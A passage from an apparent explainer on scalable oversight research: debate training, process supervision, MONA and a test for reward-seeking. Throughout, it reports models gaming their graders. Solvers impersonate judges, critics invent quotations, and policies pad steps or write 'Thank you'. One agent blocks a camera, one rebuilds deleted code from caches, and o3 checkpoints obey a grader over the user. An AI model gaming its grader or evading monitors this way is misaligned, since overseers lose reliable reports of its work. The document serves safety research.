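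If the prover can find only fragile arguments, the rules reject its answer even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable, and suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The work is purely theoretical and assumes that the judge's final check is right.

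### From helping judges to training debaters

Early experiments tested whether reading a debate helps a judge, usually by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for an answer without an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller benefits on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, so some of the earlier advantage probably came from debaters finding relevant quotations.

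Two teams had also trained debaters by 2024, but they assigned each debater an answer to defend, right or wrong. That can teach a model to argue well, but not to choose better answers. To find out whether debate improves a model's answers, researchers have to let the model choose its own answers and train it on the judge's verdicts.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic against a solver on competition mathematics, where they could check every final answer. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles, writing a solution as the solver and then a short critique of it as the critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. The judge solved about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at the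 start, but that model soon overtook it.

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Each training batch was about half solutions and half critiques, and both updated the same weights. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. A third version rewarded the solver for matching the known answer, which gives an approximate ceiling.

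| Who trains | Where the reward comes from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic | Judge, after reading the critique | 74.7% |
| Solver alone | Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the performance gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The averages cover three baseline runs and four debate runs, but the ceiling comes from a single run, so the percentage is less precise than it looks. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but notes that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

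Debate's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. With further training, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate stayed near its highest value. The team could find the baseline's peak only because it had the correct answers. A developer without them wouldn't know when to stop training and could easily end up with a model whose accuracy was well below 72.6%.

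### Measuring the judge as training proceeds

To track whether the solver was fooling the judge, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers throughout training. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here a is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, b the number of wrong ones it accepts, c the number of correct ones it rejects, and d the number of wrong ones it rejects. An invented example shows why ordinary accuracy isn't enough:

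| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Late in training | 69 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 71% | 0.14 |

By the end, this judge accepts nearly everything. An accuracy of 71% sounds tolerable, but a judge that accepted every solution would score 70%.

In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily. The solver had learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem itself faulty. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

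With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver didn't develop the impersonation habit, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. Even a solver instructed to give wrong answers went back to solving problems correctly, because correct solutions were easier to defend, and it reached about the same peak accuracy. This is a mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a learned goal.

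When the reward came from known answers, the solver did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the reward came from a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick that fools the judge on a few training problems could therefore work on many others, which may help explain why judge-fooling spreads so quickly.

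### The critic learns to fool the judge too

The critic earns reward for every rejection, including rejections of correct solutions. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton that is also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

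The main runs therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. All three limits gave similar results. The critic could still reason at any length in private, but the judge saw only the short critique. A subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that stops the critic from pressuring the judge may also stop it from describing real errors.

Even with the limit, the critic quibbled about the wording of problems as well as pointing out missing steps and unjustified claims. At 150 words, it used more bold text and emphatic language. The team's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. Late in training it rarely did, and it behaved the same way when told to make the strongest case against every solution.

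Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic because only the solver's first answer is used in the finished product. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case whatever the truth. This is reasonable as long as false objections to correct solutions succeed less often than real objections to wrong ones. If the critic could get every solution rejected, training would not reward the solver more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

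### Weaker judges and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared the baseline, the ordinary debate, and a longer debate in which the solver could reply to the critique. The judge's reliability declined fastest in the baseline and slowest in the longer debate, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. The weak judge with the extra round produced almost the same accuracy as the standard judge without it. The extra round made no difference with the standard judge.

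In the shorter debate, the critic often fooled the weak judge by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question. The solver's reply could correct these false claims, though the replies also contained accusations and text in all capitals.

In a separate experiment, the team froze the solver and rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, which it learned to do reasonably well. When the team instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, progress was slow. The critic could tell good solutions from bad but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

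Whether the critic needs training at all is less certain. In Kenton's preliminary experiments, debates with a fixed critic gave results similar to the baseline or worse. But Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs, and found that adding a critic improved accuracy while optimising the critic added little. Selecting among a few outputs applies much less optimisation pressure than a full RL run, so their solver may never have found the tricks that a fixed critic would miss.

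### A similar experiment in which the judge got worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The solver's accuracy rose and ended above that of a solver trained without a critic, but the judge became much less reliable. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a version with more turns, it agreed with the solver at first and then attacked in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

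The solver could improve even while the judge was rejecting correct solutions, because RL compares answers to the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, its average reward is 0.125, so correct solutions score on average 0.075 above that and wrong ones 0.075 below. The training signal disappears only if the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

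Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to task difficulty. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model could already solve most of the problems and the judge could assess them well. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the solver by limiting its output to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left more to learn in both solving and criticising. They also used more capable models and updated all the weights.

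Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, in which the critic gains only from rejections and speaks last. But the critic in Kenton's main experiment had both advantages too. The word limit may explain as much as the difficulty of the task does, since Kenton's critic overwhelmed the judge when there was no limit. Neither team has isolated these factors. The curves Wells and colleagues published come from a single random seed, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

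### Which AI judges benefit from a critic

The judge in Kenton's main experiment started out slightly better at mathematics than the policy. Elasky and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters, using five pairs of models and no training. The stronger model in each pair solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and criticised the solution, and the weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares debate with consultancy on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

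| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge recognised correct solutions about equally well. Those judges also did less checking after the critic had raised objections, and tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they report that the same three pairs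 also improved on mathematics, and suggest that a judge needs a minimum level of ability before debate helps.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. These errors matter most for reward hacking because they reward the policy for bad work. Replies to the critique made no measurable difference, although they had helped Kenton's weak judge. This may be because Elasky's critics had not been trained to win, so they raised fewer false objections that needed rebutting.

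### Human judges

People may benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The team balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

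Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. When several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A developer could train on only these verdicts, but would have to discard many others.

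Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly and had less room to improve. When the team told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. The judge may have been following its instructions rather than failing to understand the arguments.

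Debate helps people judge more accurately, but they are still wrong in 42% of cases, and a model trained on their verdicts could learn to make them wrong more often. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily this might happen. They wrote debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or exploit people's tendency to rely on the first thing they hear. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

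No single technique had a clear effect by itself, and the team kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less influence. But RL also selects for whatever changes verdicts, and it would try far more variations. Only one side used the techniques in these debates. Two players that train against each other could both learn them, which might cancel the advantage or leave the judge with two misleading arguments.

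### Tasks without an answer key

Both 2026 training experiments used AI judges and mathematics problems with definite answers. This gives debate an advantage, because a critic can point to a false step in a calculation and a judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to separate from sound reasoning when people disagree about what a good answer is. But their task was harder than it needed to be, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Finding a mistake in the reasoning wasn't enough to decide that, since a solution with a bad step can still end in the right number.

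Using people as judges would bring back the problem of scarce feedback, so in 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts. They hoped this model would need less data than the debaters because judging is easier than debating. But it is a reward model, and can go out of date as the debaters learn new arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to provide most of the reward instead, with people writing the rules, auditing the results and revising the method.

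They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Two misaligned models could cooperate to mislead the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model is able or inclined to do this. For tasks without known answers, they suggest training small models with a small judge and checking the results with a more powerful model that is not used in training. Like the gold model in Gao's experiments, the more powerful model could reveal when the policy had begun to exploit the small judge, but it would not reveal mistakes that both judges made.

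## Process supervision: judging steps as well as results

The judge in Kenton's debate experiment assessed only a solution's final answer. Rewarding only the result like this is called outcome supervision. Process supervision rewards each step, so a bad step lowers the policy's reward even when the result is right. Like amplification, it gives people smaller pieces to judge, but the policy has already divided its work into steps.

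### A right answer reached by a wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained only on final answers. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use in two days?

| The model's solution | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
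| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Correct | Correct |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Wrong |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Wrong |

Outcome supervision gives every step the same label, based only on the final answer. For process supervision, annotators marked the first major mistake, and every step from there on counted as wrong. The last label therefore means that the solution has gone wrong by that step, even though 12 is the right number.

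The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems like this one. In the version that relied most on outcomes, the model learned to imitate whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. In another version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. People also checked the reasoning in 200 solutions from each version that had reached the right answer.

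| What the policy learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| People's solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions | Process-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| People's solutions, then RL on step scores | Process-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

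The first two policies gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on outcomes more often reached right answers by bad reasoning. The figures in the last column are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a solution and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

To train the process-based reward model, the team collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. This model did only slightly better than the outcome-trained one, which had learned something close to process supervision. The outcome-trained model's predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics, because wrong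 steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers. In other settings, a bad process may improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant gets better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Process supervision had a clearer advantage with far more labels and harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first wrong one.

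The team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, since the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. The team retrained the reward model after each of ten rounds of labelling. In a smaller experiment with simulated labels, choosing solutions in a similar way used labels about 2.6 times as efficiently as choosing at random.

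The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If three steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, the solution scores 0.29, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low.

For each of 500 test problems, the reward model picked the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time with process supervision and 72.4% with outcome supervision, while a majority vote was right 69.6% of the time. The difference grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

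The two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome-trained one had about ten times as many. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large process-trained reward model, instead of people, to label the same solutions both by step and by result. They then trained smaller reward models on each kind of label. The models trained on process labels did better at every amount of data tested.

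These results show that step labels make a reward model better at choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn what the reward model overrated.

### Training a policy against step scores

Uesato's team had trained a policy on step scores, as the last row of its table shows, but only lightly. At each step, the policy generated 96 candidates, the reward model picked one, and the policy learned to imitate the chosen steps. The training ran for at most five rounds.

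DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing its R1 reasoning model and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found such models good at ranking finished answers, which agrees with Lightman's result, and added that its failure didn't prove the method couldn't work.

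For mathematics and code, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a required format instead. One model trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. That success made outcome supervision attractive wherever a program can check the answer.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace much of the reward hacking to the way RL combines step scores. RL normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, so a policy can increase its total by adding steps that score well but accomplish nothing. They propose judging an answer by its weakest step. An invented example shows the effect of each rule:

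| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Ten steps of planning and no solution | 0.6 each | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores ranks the endless planning above the correct solution. Scoring by the weakest step reverses this, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. But it does not stop a short, useless answer from getting a high score if the reward model rates its steps highly.

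Both failures occurred in practice. Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model on Lightman's labels and used it to train Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With summed scores, a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write out its thinking without solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by the 80th update the policy was worse than before training.

Policies trained with the weakest-step rule did about as well as those trained on known answers, and needed roughly 30% as many updates. After about 270 updates, however, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had started to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model's score for each step didn't depend on later steps, so it didn't reflect the lack of a solution.

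Adding known answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems largely prevented this. The larger mathematics model averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks when trained on the mixture, compared with 48.3% when trained on known answers alone. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they leave out any later decline.

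Checking solutions against known answers can also miss bad work. In a run that used the mixture but doubled the weight on step scores, the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and the reward model's training data contained nothing like them. Training collapsed within five updates.

The reward model in these experiments never changed, and its labels described another model's solutions. Cheng and colleagues suggest retraining it alongside the policy, as Wolf's team did with ordinary reward models. Collecting new step labels from people would be expensive, so many projects generate them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step. If 12 of 16 continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75.

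This method measures whether a step leads to the right answer, which can differ from whether the step itself is correct. Tyrion's "2 days in a day" would probably score close to 1, because almost any continuation would still reach the correct answer, 12. Automatic step labels can therefore reward faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer, which process supervision was meant to prevent.

Another option is to replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a step-level reward model can be gamed like any other reward model, and proposes checking whether each operation's output has the declared type. This check needs no human labels, but an output can have the right type and still be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using step-level reward models as the main source of reward.

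### Step rewards for agents

Agents that use tools may take hundreds of actions before anyone can judge the result. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that a single reward at the end gives the policy less information about each action as tasks get longer, and that success may be too rare to learn from. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) includes a simulated task in which a policy needed more than 12 million attempts to succeed once.

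Most recent methods calculate step rewards without asking people. *ABSeeker* (2026) works backwards from the known answer to find the clues a search should uncover, then scores each search step against them. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the policy's attention, the internal weights that link later text to earlier text, to estimate which steps mattered to the final response. It then rewards or penalises those steps according to the attempt's outcome. In *3SPO* (2026), an agent earns reward for reaching a new state, for moving to one that looks closer to success, and for finishing the task.

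Estimates of a step's value can be misleading because the result also depends on what happens afterwards. An attempt may fail because a bad decision followed a good search, or succeed through a lucky guess after a careless one. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a step's estimated value less weight when differences between attempts come mainly from later events.

The problem with summed scores also appears in agents. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to inspect a series of images, save what they found and use it later. A program counted a subgoal as complete only if the agent had valid evidence for it and had completed every subgoal it depended on. The agent's progress was the share of subgoals completed.

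Suppose a task has ten subgoals and the agent takes 20 actions. If its reward after every action is the fraction of subgoals currently complete, a subgoal completed on the fifth action adds 0.1 sixteen times, or 1.6 in total, while a correct final answer on the twentieth adds 0.1 once. Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the change in this fraction, so each subgoal added 0.1 once, and losing and regaining it added nothing to the total. They also deducted a small amount for each error.

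Rewarding changes in the running total, rather than the total itself, raised the share of fully completed tasks by 3.2 percentage points. The full method reached 60%, against 48.5% for ordinary RL on final answers, though it also changed how training selected and weighted actions. It requires a program in which the subgoals and expected evidence are already specified, which is rarely available for open-ended work.

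### Written feedback at the faulty turn

Cursor's Composer works on tasks where one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a way to correct one mistake without scoring every step. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found", and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so ordinary RL does little to discourage it. Cursor handles it as follows:

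1. It inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
2. The model recalculates the probabilities of its possible outputs with the hint in view. The missing tool becomes less likely and a valid one more likely.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only.

If the model had a 20% chance of calling the missing tool without the hint and a 1% chance with it, training would push the 20% towards 1%. The model still learns from the rest of the attempt through the usual reward. Ye and Benton trained their proxy grader in a similar way, using an expert's critique as the hint.

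A hint is more informative than a low score because it describes what to do differently. It also gives the policy no separate score to maximise at that turn, although a bad hint would teach bad behaviour just as effectively. Cursor used the method for problems ranging from coding style to how the model communicates, but has not published a comparison with and without it.

Composer 2.5 still found ways to exploit rewards based on results. In one kind of training task, Cursor removed a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that it passed the tests. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function signature (the line that specifies a function's inputs and outputs) by working out the format of a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a software interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring tools, as the tests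 could not distinguish them from the intended work.

### MONA: one step at a time

A programmer can recognise the cache trick once someone points it out. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans that an overseer might not recognise as bad even after seeing every step. It defines a multi-step reward hack as a plan that needs at least two steps working together to earn high reward for undesired behaviour.

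Step rewards alone do not remove the incentive for such plans, because ordinary RL still credits each action with the rewards that come after it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it changes what each action is optimised for:

ordinary RL: reward for this action + expected rewards for later actions

MONA: reward for this action + overseer's approval of this action

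The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer can see at each step why the next action is worthwhile. If an action helps only through a later trick that the overseer doesn't foresee, it gets no extra reward.

In one of the experiments, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and for code that passed them. With invented numbers, its choice looks like this:

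| First action | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Write easy tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary RL favours easy tests because they lead to a higher total reward. Under MONA, easy and thorough tests both score 0.9 for their own step, so the model has no reason to make the tests easier. An overseer who considered coverage could break the tie by giving the thorough tests a higher score.

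Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three environments. In each one, the methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

| Environment | Result of ordinary RL | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Easy tests, and code that did badly on separate, thorough tests | Lower training reward, but better code |
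| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Decisions depended on nationality, although the summaries did not mention it | About the best score possible without using nationality |
| Push one of two boxes into a hole watched by a camera | The agent blocked the camera with a box and pushed both in for extra reward | The agent pushed in one box, as intended |

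In the loan environment, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time, so using nationality earned high reward. When the team changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality had not stopped the ordinary agent from using it. More generally, rewarding how visible reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative.

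These tests are small and deliberately constructed. The first two had only two steps each, and the team told the coding model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve. The camera environment allowed longer plans, but it was a simple grid with no language model.

### Forecasts and observed results

MONA works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. In another loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision determined the approval. The agent again learned to write summaries that let nationality affect the outcome, even though it was trained to optimise only one step ahead.

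This requirement rules out Monte Carlo step labels and rewards such as *AttnSR*'s, because both depend on how an attempt turns out. It also conflicts with the earlier finding that evaluators give better feedback after seeing the simulated consequences of advice. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such feedback can reduce flattery, which is a fault in a single answer, but argue that it can reward multi-step plans nobody understands. They consider it safer to base feedback on forecasts and address single-step faults in other ways.

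Overseers can look ahead to different degrees when judging an action. In the strictest version, they approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for overseers to forecast the action's value assuming the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. This allows more plans, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have carried out. At the other extreme, if overseers wait for the real outcome and reward that, the method becomes ordinary RL.

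### The cost in performance

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake at first but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning that move, because experts would not have approved of it. In Go, this restriction would only be a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be faulty, a high-scoring plan that the overseer doesn't understand could either be a good plan or exploit a flaw in the reward.

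Developers can compromise by training the agent to look a few steps ahead. In the camera environment, looking further ahead made the agent more likely to complete the task but also more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's forecasts were less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do well. Even with quite inaccurate forecasts, the team could find a number of steps at which the agent completed the task without blocking the camera.

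In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can't follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward. They thought it might be useful earlier where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

MONA does not stop faults that need only one step. In the coding environment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. The agent also has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are, so the evaluators in Wen's experiment would be just as vulnerable to a convincing wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, which may mean very short steps for a highly capable system.

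MONA also removes only the incentive that this stage of RL creates. A model that picked up a goal elsewhere in training, such as getting high scores, could still pursue it over many steps.

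## Testing whether a model follows the intended value or the grader

A model that pursues high scores may not show it in its behaviour. Suppose a coding agent can't finish a task without breaking a rule, and it honestly reports that it failed. It may have learned to value honesty, or it may be a reward-seeker that expects graders to score honest reports highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a test to tell these two cases apart.

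Ordinary tests don't distinguish a model that does what its developers wanted from a reward-seeker, because both would pass. Longer training can make the two harder to tell apart, because the model gets more practice at predicting its grader. The reward-seeker also scores higher wherever the grader is wrong.

In one example the researchers picked, a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model for an odd number, but stray metadata showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model identified the conflict and gave an even number. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, an early and a late checkpoint chose their final action to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts. They mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30% to 32% of attempts, so a developer relying on the reasoning would have missed some cases.

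### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognise a test. One model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model's memory through further training:

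1. They choose two ways of writing code that exclude each other, such as for-loops and list comprehensions (a more compact way to build a list in Python).
2. They describe two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped.
3. A language model turns these descriptions into memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference.
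4. One copy of the checkpoint trains on the first world's documents, and another copy on the second's.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the team compares how often they use comprehensions.

The documents cover only what graders and people prefer, never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

An earlier version of the test failed because it taught the model only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that follows users' preferences might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. Teaching the model that the two parties' preferences conflict prevents this.

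The result is a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of programs that use comprehensions when the grader rewards them and users prefer loops, and p₂ is the share that use comprehensions when the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users' preferences. Log-odds give fair weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 50% to 67% and one from 98% to 99% both roughly double the odds, so each adds about 0.7 to the log-odds.

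To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team attributes this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its goal least well of the three. That is plausible, but it means a model's absolute score is harder to interpret than a change in its score.

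Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models for a harder check. Both had learned through RL to pass coding tests by editing the test files. When the grader's preference for comprehensions was reversed, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b changed how often it used them by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour, while the version trained to cheat shifted by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 2 points in the unmodified version and 15 in the version trained to cheat. Redwood had already judged that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that.

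### Promises kept and broken during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Using three features of coding style, they tested whether the model favoured the preferences of the grader over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of the other three grew between the first and last checkpoints. Its preferences among those three changed much less.

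Later checkpoints might have recalled the documents better, which would widen the gap even if the model had favoured the grader all along. The team examined this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the change. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the other three main sets of tasks, including the most realistic one.

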